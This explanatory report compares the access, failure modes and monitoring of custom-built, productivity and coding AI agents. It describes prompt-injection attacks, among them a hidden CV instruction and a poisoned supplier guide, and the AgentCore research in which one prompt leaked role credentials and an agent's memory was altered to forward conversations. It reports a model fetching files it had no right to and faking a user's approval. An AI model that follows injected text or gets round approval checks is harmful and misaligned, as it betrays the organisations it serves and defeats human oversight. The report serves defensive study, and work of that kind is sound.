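# Custom-built, productivity and coding AI agents: what each can access, how each fails, and how to monitor it

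## What are the three types of agent, and how does each get its access?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only produces text, an agent can search a mailbox, change a record in a database or run a program, and it chooses its next step as it goes. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a Huawei research paper on authorisation, similarly defines agentic AI as software that incorporates a language model and can plan and carry out actions on its own, based on a user's input and its awareness of the context.

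Straiker's *The Year Agents Entered The Workforce* (2026), a threat report from a company that sells agent security, divides the agents found in businesses into three types. Custom-built agents, which Straiker calls "first-party", are those an organisation builds for its own systems. Productivity agents read and act in people's mail, calendars, files and chat. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's machine or a build server. All three can use the same language model. They differ mainly in what the surrounding software lets the model access, and on whose authority.

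A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or log in to anything, so software called the harness does this for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, uses the term to mean the layer connecting a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives the details, such as "search the calendar, Thursday, nine to five". The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer. A substantial task repeats this loop many times.

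Many tools connect to the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. For example, if a company puts an MCP server in front of its ticketing system, any compatible agent can search or change tickets, within the permissions the company has set for that connection.

Because the harness carries out the agent's actions, it (or a tool server behind it) also presents the credential, which is the key, token or user account that the receiving system checks. A credential determines only what that system will accept, so it can let an agent do things nobody assigned to it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it would keep the invoices moving, the vendor and amount may both fall within the agent's payment limits, and the payment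 system would accept the credential. But renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job.

### Custom-built agents: an identity of their own

Teams build these agents on platforms such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft Foundry, Google Gemini Enterprise and Snowflake Cortex, or write them from scratch. Most seem to be written from scratch. *The Agentic Pulse*, a study by Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, found that 81% of cloud-deployed agents run on frameworks that customers manage themselves. The agents typically sort support tickets, approve expenses and investigate faults in production. They often start on a schedule or when a message arrives, with no one operating them.

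An agent that runs with no user present can't use a person's login, so it needs its own identity. One common option is a service account, which Google defines as an account that belongs to an application instead of an individual user. Its credentials include a unique email address and at least one pair of cryptographic keys. The application signs a request with its private key, Google's authorisation server returns an access token with a limited lifetime, and the application sends that token with each call. Whoever configured the account decided beforehand what it could do, and no user sees a consent screen.

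Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the same with an execution role, a cloud identity that a service takes on while it runs the agent. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* describes the role's two policies. The trust policy names who may take on the role, here the AgentCore service acting within the customer's own account. The permissions policy lists what the holder may then do. AWS's sample policy lets an agent fetch its program image, write logs and performance data, request identity tokens and call language models. It doesn't give access to any business database, so a team that wants the agent to read customer records has to add that permission or supply a separate credential. The sample is still fairly broad, since it covers every foundation model on the service and every image repository the account holds in that region.

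AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* includes the example of an agent that collects data from several internal systems on a schedule and stores the result in a data warehouse. A run might go as follows. At the scheduled time, AgentCore assumes the execution role and receives temporary credentials. The harness presents those credentials to the model service, and the model replies with a tool call to fetch the day's orders. The agent then presents a separate client credential for the order system to an authorisation server and receives an access token. The order system checks the token and returns the data. The harness repeats the exchange for each remaining system and for the warehouse. AWS stores the underlying secrets outside the agent's code, so the code handles tokens but never the secrets. The agent uses its own identity with every system, and its permissions don't depend on who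 benefits from the run.

That last property suits a nightly data job but is a poor fit for a personnel system. If employees asked an agent about their benefits and it used its own credential, that credential would need access to everyone's records, and only the agent's own behaviour would prevent it from showing one employee another's salary. AWS addresses this with a token exchange. An employee signs in to the agent, and the identity service validates her token and exchanges it for a new one that carries both her identity and the agent's. The personnel application then applies its existing rules and returns only what she could see by opening it herself. A custom-built agent can therefore act under a user's identity as well as its own, and AWS expects many agents to mix the patterns. For example, a customer service agent might read a customer's data with that customer's consent and search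 the company knowledge base with its own credential.

The exchange is only as reliable as the evidence that Sarah is present. AWS's sample role also lets an agent get a token for a user by supplying a user identifier as plain text, which isn't checked against the company's sign-in system. If a production application holds signed user tokens, AWS advises denying that permission and keeping the one that requires a signed token.

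In large custom systems, an agent may start other agents to handle parts of a job. According to Token Security, sub-agents that share the first agent's identity each inherit all of its permissions. To address this, AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), the service will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

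### Productivity agents: permission from the user

ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and Claude Cowork are current examples. Such an agent is useful only if it can get at a person's mail and documents, and the person should not have to hand over a password for that. OAuth, the standard that most large services use for this purpose, replaces the password with a token that opens part of the account. For a Google account the process runs like this:

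1. The agent's maker registers the product with Google and receives a client ID, usually with a client secret. These identify the application and give it no access to anybody's data.
2. A user chooses to connect the account. The agent sends the user's browser to Google with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "edit calendar events".
3. The user logs in on Google's own page, so the password goes to Google alone. Google then displays the consent screen, where the user can grant or refuse the permissions on the list.
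4. Google returns an authorisation code. The agent's server exchanges the code for an access token, which opens the granted scopes for a limited time, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Suppose the user now asks the agent to arrange a meeting, email the invitation and save an agenda. The model first makes a tool call to find a free hour, and the harness sends it to the calendar service with an access token. The service checks that the token covers calendars and returns the free times. The model then drafts the invitation and makes a tool call to send it. The harness needs a token with a mail scope to send the invitation and one with a file scope to save the agenda. A single access token can cover several services if the user granted access to them together, but a token that covers only the calendar doesn't give access to the address book. If a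 token has expired when the agent needs it, the agent's server uses the refresh token to get a new access token from Google, without the user seeing this or having to be present.

Scopes limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform, while the user's own rights determine which items it can act on. An agent with permission to read files can therefore read every file the user can open, including those colleagues have shared over the years. Similarly, a scope for sending mail does not restrict the agent to the recipients or topics the user had in mind. Google recommends that applications request each scope when they need it, such as asking for calendar access when the user first tries to save an event. This makes the consent screen easier to understand, but the grant persists after the task is finished.

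Ibrahim and Li raise the related objection that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, so they cannot respond to changing circumstances. In their example, an employee wants her email agent to read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network, but a list of scopes cannot express that condition. They also note that OAuth works poorly when agents pass work to other agents, because each further step needs another token nested in the last. They propose evaluating the delegation at each request, using current conditions, and leaving the organisation's existing access rules in place underneath.

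Many workplace assistants don't use OAuth at all. Token Security reports that 51% of the external actions configured for what it calls agentic chatbots, such as custom GPTs and Copilot agents, rely on hard-coded credentials. The company sells a product that finds such credentials, and its figures come from its own customers, so they may not hold for other businesses. For example, a sales manager might build a custom assistant, paste in an administrator's key for the customer database and share the assistant with the whole sales department. Everyone in the department can then query the database with an administrator's rights, and no consent screen appears. Uploaded files cause the same problem, because a document in the assistant's knowledge base loses the access restrictions it had in its original folder.

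### Coding agents: the developer's own rights

Coding agents include Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), so older security reports call it Cursor. These agents need no new grant of access when they run on a developer's machine. An operating system runs every program under a user's account and checks that account whenever the program opens a file. A coding agent that a developer starts in a terminal runs under the developer's account, and so do the commands it launches.

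In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug in a private code repository. The harness presents an API key or a login token when it contacts the model provider. The model then requests the source files, which the operating system allows without a token because the program is running under the developer's account. The model edits a file and requests a test run, and the test program also starts with the developer's rights. Finally, the agent pushes its fix to GitHub and opens a draft for review. If it uses the same key or saved login as the developer's own tools, GitHub treats the push as the developer's.

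Besides that saved login, a working developer's machine tends to hold cloud keys, database passwords and access tokens in configuration files, so that tools can run without prompting for them each time. Claude Code, for example, stores its own keys in the macOS Keychain where it can, and on Linux in a file that only the user's account can read. Such file permissions keep out other people who use the machine, but not programs running as the same user, which include the agent's shell commands. A key found this way can also give access to systems well beyond the laptop. Token Security reports that 22.2% of local agents have direct access to databases, knowledge bases or similar data services.

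Whether the agent uses all of these rights depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code's permission modes control which actions go ahead. In manual mode, it asks the developer before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, which interactive terminal sessions start in, a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Neither mode limits what a command can access once it is running. According to Anthropic's documentation, even in manual mode, a shell command that the developer approves can write anywhere the developer's account can.

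A sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, works at that lower level. Claude Code has one for shell commands, which is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but the default settings still let them read most of the computer, including credential files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default, typically confined to the current workspace and with network access off, and asks when a task needs more. "The developer's own rights" is therefore best taken as an upper limit, since some products start close to it and others well below.

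### Other ways to divide agents

Straiker's three types are useful for predicting the consequences of an attack. *Three Roles, Three Blast Radii* pairs each type of access with the harm that a successful attack tends to cause. An agent's "blast radius" is the harm it can still do after every enforced control has been applied. *How We Know This Is Real*, which covers the report's methods, instead sorts Straiker's 1,700 or more exploits by five "form factors": productivity, coding, browser, desktop and command line. Custom-built agents are not on that list, although the report presents them as one of the three types. Straiker seems to have gathered its evidence under one scheme and presented it under another. The three types are still a reasonable way to think about access, but they are a vendor's framing, not an industry standard. Zenity, a competitor, counts five types, partly because it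 separates the agents that business staff assemble on low-code platforms from those that engineers write.

OpenAI divides agents by who manages them, the enterprise or a platform provider, and by whether the harness runs locally, remotely or across both. An enterprise that runs the agent on its own infrastructure is responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls. When a provider runs the harness, it takes on much of the work of securing the service and keeping customers separate, and it must protect any credentials it stores. The enterprise is still responsible for which data and applications it lets the agent use. This is the more helpful division for deciding who fixes a fault or whom to ask for evidence.

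It also separates cases that Straiker's types group together. Claude Code is always a coding agent, but its access depends on where it runs. On a laptop, it has the access of the developer's account. In a cloud session hosted by Anthropic, it works in an isolated virtual machine, which holds a short-lived credential valid only for that session. The developer's GitHub credential stays outside the machine, and a proxy attaches it to traffic bound for GitHub. An organisation can instead route cloud sessions to its own servers, but it is then responsible for isolation and GitHub credentials. The interface doesn't reliably show where the agent runs, because Claude Code's Remote Control feature displays a session in a web browser while all the commands run on the developer's local machine.

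Token Security sorts agents by whose identity they use and what starts them, which gives three types: agentic chatbots, local agents and production agents. Chatbots wait for a person's prompt and often run on a key that their creator supplied. Local agents also start from a person's request, but they use that person's identity. Production agents have provisioned identities and often start without a request. They correspond closely to Straiker's custom-built type, but the other two types do not match Straiker's remaining categories. A coding tool and a general office assistant on the same laptop can both be local agents, and Token Security puts an engineer's custom chatbot in the same category as a salesperson's.

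This is probably the best of the three schemes for finding agents or reading an audit log. An agent with its own service identity is logged under its own name, while a local agent's actions appear as ordinary activity by the employee. Telling the agent from the employee is often effectively impossible without monitoring on the machine itself. Token Security classes 68.6% of the agents in its customers' environments as local, the hardest type to see.

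The table below gives the typical case for each of Straiker's types. The last row depends most on where the harness runs, and some agents combine features from more than one column.

| | Custom-built agent | Productivity agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose identity it uses** | Its own service account or execution role; sometimes a user's identity alongside | The user's, through OAuth tokens; sometimes a shared key supplied by the assistant's creator | The developer's operating-system account and saved logins |
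| **Where it runs** | The organisation's cloud account or servers | Usually the provider's platform | The developer's machine, a build server or a hosted virtual machine |
| **What it reads** | Internal databases, company documents, incoming tickets and messages | Mail, calendars, files, chat and web pages open to the user | Source code and, unless a sandbox prevents it, other files the developer can open, stored keys included |
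| **What it can change** | Whatever its role and separate credentials permit, such as records, payments or cloud resources | Whatever the scopes or key permit, such as sending mail, editing files or moving meetings | Local files and settings, code repositories, and any system the stored keys open |
| **Who controls the logs** | The organisation, mostly in its own cloud account | The agent's provider and the connected services, which decide what the organisation can see | The developer's machine holds the local record; connected services log the developer; the host logs cloud sessions |

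## Why does the same fault do different damage in different agents?

Suppose an attacker plants the same false data where three agents will read it. According to Straiker's *The Three Agent Types*, the attacker can end up running code on a laptop through a coding agent, leaking files from a shared drive through a productivity agent, or compromising the whole enterprise through a custom-built agent. In Straiker's account, the layer under attack, such as the data an agent reads, determines how the attack works, and the type of agent determines the consequence. Straiker sells protection against these outcomes and chose them as typical, and the controls around an agent can change them a good deal. But the basic idea seems right, because all three types share the language model's weakness and the damage depends on what the harness can do on the model's behalf.

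### Why can't a model tell instructions from data?

The weakness is prompt injection, in which an agent reads some content and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes recruiting software that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. He has no access to the software, but it will process what he wrote.

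David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix.

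The harness puts tags around each passage to mark it as a user's message, a tool's output and so on, and model makers train their models to treat tool output as information only. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put real user messages inside tool tags, which is roughly how an injected command reaches an agent. In all four models tested, the way the messages sounded outweighed their tags, and the probe gave a probability of 76% to 88% that they were user text.

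This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same request for a secret file in web pages, varied the wording around it, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent complied 2% of the time when the request registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most as user text. The four probed models were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

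The best current models resist attacks much better. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that attacks from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against it 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 24% to 53% for most rival models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's own later figures, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

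A determined attacker does far better than a fixed benchmark suggests. Anthropic ran an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 scenarios. A safeguard that inspects tool results cut the rate to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The test is deliberately harsh, because a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets so many attempts. In the run without the safeguard, every successful attack hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter flags a request as related to hacking. But customers use the two models together, so the combined rate is probably what matters to them.

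Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers retrained a small model separately on the output of two automated attack tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks succeeded on at most 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and on at most 11 against the one trained on the smaller. The researchers attribute this to the larger collection consisting mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

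After some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from one assistant had failed, Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", accepted that training had made such attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows a planted instruction can do only what the harness and its credentials allow. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early failure of this kind in a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file,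 which was in the same folder. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there.

The user had supplied only a file name, and the permission to write to the file came from the compiler. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the user and the company, with no way to specify which applied to a given file. His remedy was to have the user pass along the right to write to a file together with the file's identity. A user with no right to change the billing file could not then have used the compiler to change it.

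An agent that reads a supplier's email is in much the same position, because it takes in the supplier's words while holding the company's credentials. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can rewrite a compiler to keep two authorities apart, but a model has already mixed its sources by the time it produces a tool call. He advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the agent can use its tools directly. He also passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading mail from strangers would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This is sound advice, but a mail assistant that followed it could hardly reply to messages.

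### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An agent with access only to public information has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that its owner wrote and controls, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it can't send information out, it may gather the data but can't deliver them. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. This is hard because any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link can carry data. An agent that can read and send email from a single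 mailbox meets all three conditions.

None of this deals with destructive actions. An attacker who wants a company's records deleted doesn't need anything sent back, so an agent with no outside channel can still delete them. The agent doesn't need access to private data either, only permission to delete. Keeping out untrusted content stops the attacker's instruction, but the agent can still delete the wrong records by mistake.

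Noyan (2026) argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that permission to read mainly creates a risk of theft, while permission to write lets an attacker leave lasting changes or impersonate someone. His proposed system turns Willison's conditions into a fixed rule: an agent that can query the company database loses access to external email and web requests. Such an agent could still alter tickets or post in the company chat if its other permissions allowed it.

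Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* widens the last condition to cover any ability to "change state or communicate externally". Within a session, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and make changes or send messages. The rule therefore covers an injected command to delete records. But Meta wrote it to limit the worst results of prompt injection, and an agent that reads only trusted text can satisfy it and still wreck a database through its own error.

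### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

Measures that don't depend on an attacker are more useful for comparing agents. OpenAI defines three:

- **Reach** covers the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. OpenAI's term is "reachable surface".
- **Effective blast radius**, the "blast radius" of the previous section, is the harm that enforced controls still leave possible.
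- **Maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is wide because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't disclose data that way on its own. But it can still read the records, and the data may get out some other way, so the blast radius is larger than it seems from the approval step alone.

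The invoice agent from the previous section, which renews a subscription without authority, shows that an agent can do damage without an attacker. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may try to pay. A payment limit restricts how much money it can spend, but not the legal commitments it can make. Unless the renewal needs separate approval, the worst outcome is a contract that nobody authorised, even though no input was malicious.

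Models sometimes use their access in ways nobody intended. An outside partner of Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a closed environment that let it submit code to an external compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have had. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, but concluded that models without clear task boundaries will use every tool they have, sometimes in surprising ways. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* warns that an agent may attempt an unsafe shortcut on a long task even without a prompt injection.

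Under the definitions, a control reduces the blast radius only if it is *enforced*, so a line in the agent's instructions doesn't count. Security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, make the same point in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*: "The model is never the control." The decision that limits the maximum completed effect must also be *independent* of the agent. In one case that Anthropic found in its internal use, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

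### One document, three agents

The following example and its figures are invented. A supplier sends a manufacturer a 30-page guide to its prices, payment terms and electronic invoice format. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the guide to send out confidential material and replace the supplier's bank details. A custom-built finance agent reads the guide to update payment terms. The purchasing manager asks her mail assistant to summarise it. A developer gives it to a coding agent that is writing a program to import the supplier's invoices. In all three cases, the model follows the hidden instruction.

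| Invented example | Finance agent | Mail assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the credential allows** | Reading and changing 4,000 supplier records; paying invoices | Reading the manager's 60,000 messages and 9,000 files; sending mail in her name | Using whatever the developer's account can open, including 40 code repositories and a stored key to a test database with 200,000 customer records |
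| **What the environment blocks** | All connections except those to the supplier database, the bank and the model provider | Running programs, opening web addresses and contacting the payment system | Writing outside the project folder; connecting to anything except the code-hosting service |
| **What needs approval** | Payments above €10,000 | Messages to outside addresses | Merging code into the main version |
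| **Which effects remain** | New bank details for the supplier; payments of up to €10,000 each | Messages to colleagues in the manager's name | Altered code awaiting review; a stored key leaving through the code-hosting service |
| **Maximum completed effect** | €45,000 paid to the attacker | A false request from the manager in a colleague's inbox | A working key to 200,000 customer records in the attacker's hands |

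The finance agent has no email or web access, so Willison's conditions for data theft aren't met, but the money still goes to the wrong account. The supplier has six unpaid invoices of €7,500 each, all below the approval threshold. The threshold applies to the size of a payment, but the damage came from the change of bank details, which needed no approval.

The mail assistant has access to far more confidential material, but it can complete the least here, almost entirely because messages to outside addresses need the manager's approval. Without that setting, it could send any of the 9,000 files to the attacker, which is the outcome Straiker considers typical. The result also depends on who receives its internal messages. A colleague in accounts might question a request to change a supplier's bank details, but if the accounts inbox feeds the finance agent, there may be no colleague to question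 it, and the mail assistant's maximum completed effect rises to the same €45,000.

The coding agent's sandbox restricts writing and network traffic but allows the agent to read the stored key. The one outside service the agent can contact also hosts public projects, so the key can leave through an approved destination. The agent can't connect to the test database, but the database accepts connections from the internet, so the attacker can use the key from elsewhere. Code review protects the main version of the software but not the key, which keeps working after the session ends until someone revokes it.

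The guide could also be wrong without an attacker, for example because it is out of date and lists a bank account the supplier has since closed. The mail assistant would then repeat the old details in its summary, and the coding agent would write an importer that rejects valid invoices. The finance agent would replace the correct details in the supplier's record with the old ones and send the same €45,000 to the closed account, although this time the bank would probably return it.

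## What can go wrong when a custom-built agent runs on its own credentials?

Teams often give a custom-built agent a credential broad enough for every request it might receive, and the agent uses it even when a request concerns a single record. The hypothetical finance agent, for example, could change all 4,000 supplier records because any of them might need an update one day. With such broad access, an agent may give ordinary users information they have no right to see, even without an attacker. An attacker who takes over the agent can reach everything the credential covers, which in some cloud accounts has included all the other agents.

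### Why a shared agent holds more access than its users

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes an example from AWS in which Sales and Finance staff look up customers through the same agent. Sales staff may see contracts, pricing strategies and the sales pipeline, while Finance staff may see invoices, payment records and financial reports. If the agent has one credential of its own, that credential must give access to all six kinds of record, even though each user may see only three. Each department that starts using the agent adds to what the credential must cover.

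Suppose a salesperson who isn't allowed to see payment records asks the agent why a customer hasn't renewed. The agent searches everything it can, finds in the payment records that the customer is disputing two invoices, and mentions this in its answer. The database allows the search because the agent's credential covers those records, and it can't detect that the question came from a salesperson. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, although nobody tried to trick the agent. The salesperson may not realise that the answer came from records she isn't allowed to see.

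Rules in the agent's instructions won't reliably prevent this, because nothing enforces them. According to Help Net Security, the specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute want the company's existing access system to limit the query to the user's permissions and filter the results before they reach the model. The timing matters because once the model receives a payment record, information from it can turn up in a summary or comparison, even if the model never quotes the record.

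Shrinking a shared agent's own credential doesn't solve the problem either, because a credential narrow enough for every user may be too narrow to be useful to any of them. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports AWS's advice that an execution role should have no more privileges than the users who invoke the agent. This is clear enough for an agent with one user, but an agent shared by Sales and Finance could have only the permissions that both teams have, which might cover little more than customers' names and addresses.

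Sometimes the credential belongs to the person who built the agent. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents with little or no code, let makers choose whether a connected tool ran on the user's login or the maker's. If it ran on the maker's, everyone who used the agent got the maker's access, just as they would if the maker had pasted a key into a shared assistant. Agents that started on an event, such as an incoming email, used the maker's credentials for that trigger, since no user was there to sign in.

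### The default role in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The best-documented cases come from AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents. Several security companies have examined it closely and published what they found, so these cases don't show that AgentCore is worse than its rivals.

AgentCore runs each agent in a small virtual machine and offers it managed services. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* lists memory, a gateway to tools, an identity service and a code interpreter (a sandbox where the agent can run programs) among them. The virtual machines keep the agents' running code separate, but the memories and program images are stored in the customer's AWS account, and an agent's execution role determines which of them it can use.

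Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit created by default. The toolkit lets a developer deploy an agent with one command, which sets up the agent's runtime, a memory store, a repository for its program image and an execution role. The role's permissions named a type of resource but not a particular one, so they applied to every resource of that type in the account. An agent with this role could:

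- read and alter the memories of all the other agents, including their conversations with users;
- run code in any code interpreter in the account;
- download any program image in the account, including those of software that had nothing to do with agents;
- invoke any other agent.

The code interpreters are riskier than they may appear because each can have its own role. An agent with limited permissions could send code to an interpreter with broader ones, and the code would run with the interpreter's permissions.

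One permission could also help an attacker use another. Opening another agent's memory required the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess, but the role also let the attacker download that agent's program image, which contained the identifier. Unit 42 called the combined effect "Agent God Mode". This was a demonstration by researchers whose employer sells tools for finding overly broad permissions, but AWS did not dispute what the role allowed.

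In a hypothetical account with 20 agents, each agent has one memory that holds 500 conversations. An attacker who takes over one agent can read all 10,000 conversations if its role is account-wide, but only 500 if the role covers just that agent's own memory. Account-wide roles also expose each memory to a compromise of any of the other 19 agents. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, a given memory has a 2% chance of being exposed under scoped roles, because an attacker can reach it only through its own agent. Under account-wide roles, an attacker can reach it through any of the 20 agents, so the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

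| Invented account of 20 agents | One role for the whole account | One role per team of five agents | One role per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memories within reach of one compromised agent** | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| **Conversations in those memories** | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| **Yearly chance that an attacker can reach a given memory** | 33% | 10% | 2% |

Real agents built from the same template tend to share weaknesses, so their risks are not independent. That would lower the 33% somewhat, but it also means that several agents could be compromised at once. Agents also differ in how exposed they are. A public chatbot receives text from anyone, while a payroll agent may receive it only from the personnel department. But if the chatbot runs under an account-wide role, an attacker who compromises it can also reach the payroll agent's memory.

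Scoping the memory permission would not be enough if the role still allowed the attacker to invoke the other 19 agents. The attacker could ask each agent for the contents of its memory, and the agent would retrieve them using its own role.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS replied with clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are meant for development and testing. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates Unit 42's publication to 8 April 2026 and calls the problem a failure of authorisation design that no single patch could fix. SecureW2 sells identity products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

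AWS has a point, since starter tools usually favour convenience and customers are responsible for their own roles. But once the toolkit has produced a working agent, a developer has little reason to replace its role, because nothing breaks if she leaves it in place.

### From one prompt to every agent in the account

Unit 42 began with an agent that an attacker already controlled. Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, showed how an outsider could gain that control. It presented the work at a conference in Toronto on 8 October 2026, according to the Italian blog post *AgentCorruption* (Spcnet.it, 2026).

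The researchers started with a public agent, such as a customer support chatbot, that had a tool for making web requests or running commands. They used a single malicious prompt to make it disclose the temporary credentials of its own execution role. They then used these credentials from their own computer, which bypassed any instructions, output filters or approval steps built into the agent.

Eswar reports that the role let the researchers find and invoke other agents in the same account and region, download their program images, and read and change their stored conversations. The role also gave them access to keys for connected services, so the damage could have spread beyond AWS. In one demonstration, the researchers altered an agent's long-term memory so that the agent kept forwarding new conversations to them. Spcnet.it notes that the forwarding would continue even after the company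 closed the original way in.

Zenity reported the problem to AWS on 25 December 2025, and AWS made two repairs. From 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents needed a session token before they could get their role's credentials, which makes the theft much harder if an agent can only fetch web addresses. The role kept its broad permissions for longer. On 29 September 2026, Zenity observed that AWS had removed the permissions to invoke other agents widely, read their conversations and retrieve stored secrets. SC Media also reports that the excessive permissions lasted until at least September.

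Unit 42 and Zenity describe default roles with much the same rights. If these are the same role, AWS took more than ten months from Unit 42's first report to narrow it, and for much of that time the main protection was the warning in the documentation. Narrowing the default doesn't by itself change roles that already exist in customers' accounts, so companies that deployed agents before October should check theirs.

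AWS replied that an agent's access to its role's credentials is documented and expected, and that reaching another account would require explicit authorisation. Its documentation warns that any code or person inside the virtual machine can retrieve the credentials. A company should therefore assume that whoever controls an agent can also use its role's credentials. The stricter procedure doesn't change that for an agent that can run commands.

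According to Spcnet.it, nobody has observed the attack outside Zenity's research. That is mildly reassuring at best, because an attacker using an agent's valid role can look much like the agent itself.

### When the sandbox holds but the role does not

A stronger sandbox around the agent would not have prevented any of this, because the stolen credentials work outside it. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a particularly clear case found by BeyondTrust, a company that sells protection for privileged accounts.

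The AgentCore Python software kit includes a function that installs extra packages in the code interpreter. The function did not check package names strictly enough, so an attacker could use a crafted name to run commands. The name could come from a user, from content the agent was processing or from a list of required packages in someone else's code. The virtual machine kept the commands inside the interpreter, but the researchers could still read the temporary credentials of the role attached to the interpreter.

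Credentials could leak only if text under an attacker's influence reached the function, the company was running a vulnerable version, and it had attached a role to a custom code interpreter. Without a role, the attacker could still run commands in the sandbox, but it held no AWS credentials to steal. A role that could read one storage folder would give the attacker that folder, while a broad role could also give access to other AWS services. AWS rated the severity of the flaws at 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.4 on a newer one, but a single score doesn't reflect how much the damage varies between customers.

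AWS had to fix the function twice. GitLab's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), dated 19 June, describes the first flaw, which AWS fixed in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust then found a way around the new check. AWS announced this second flaw on 23 July in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) and fixed it in version 1.18.1. Customers who can't upgrade should not pass package names from untrusted sources, or from the model itself, to the function.

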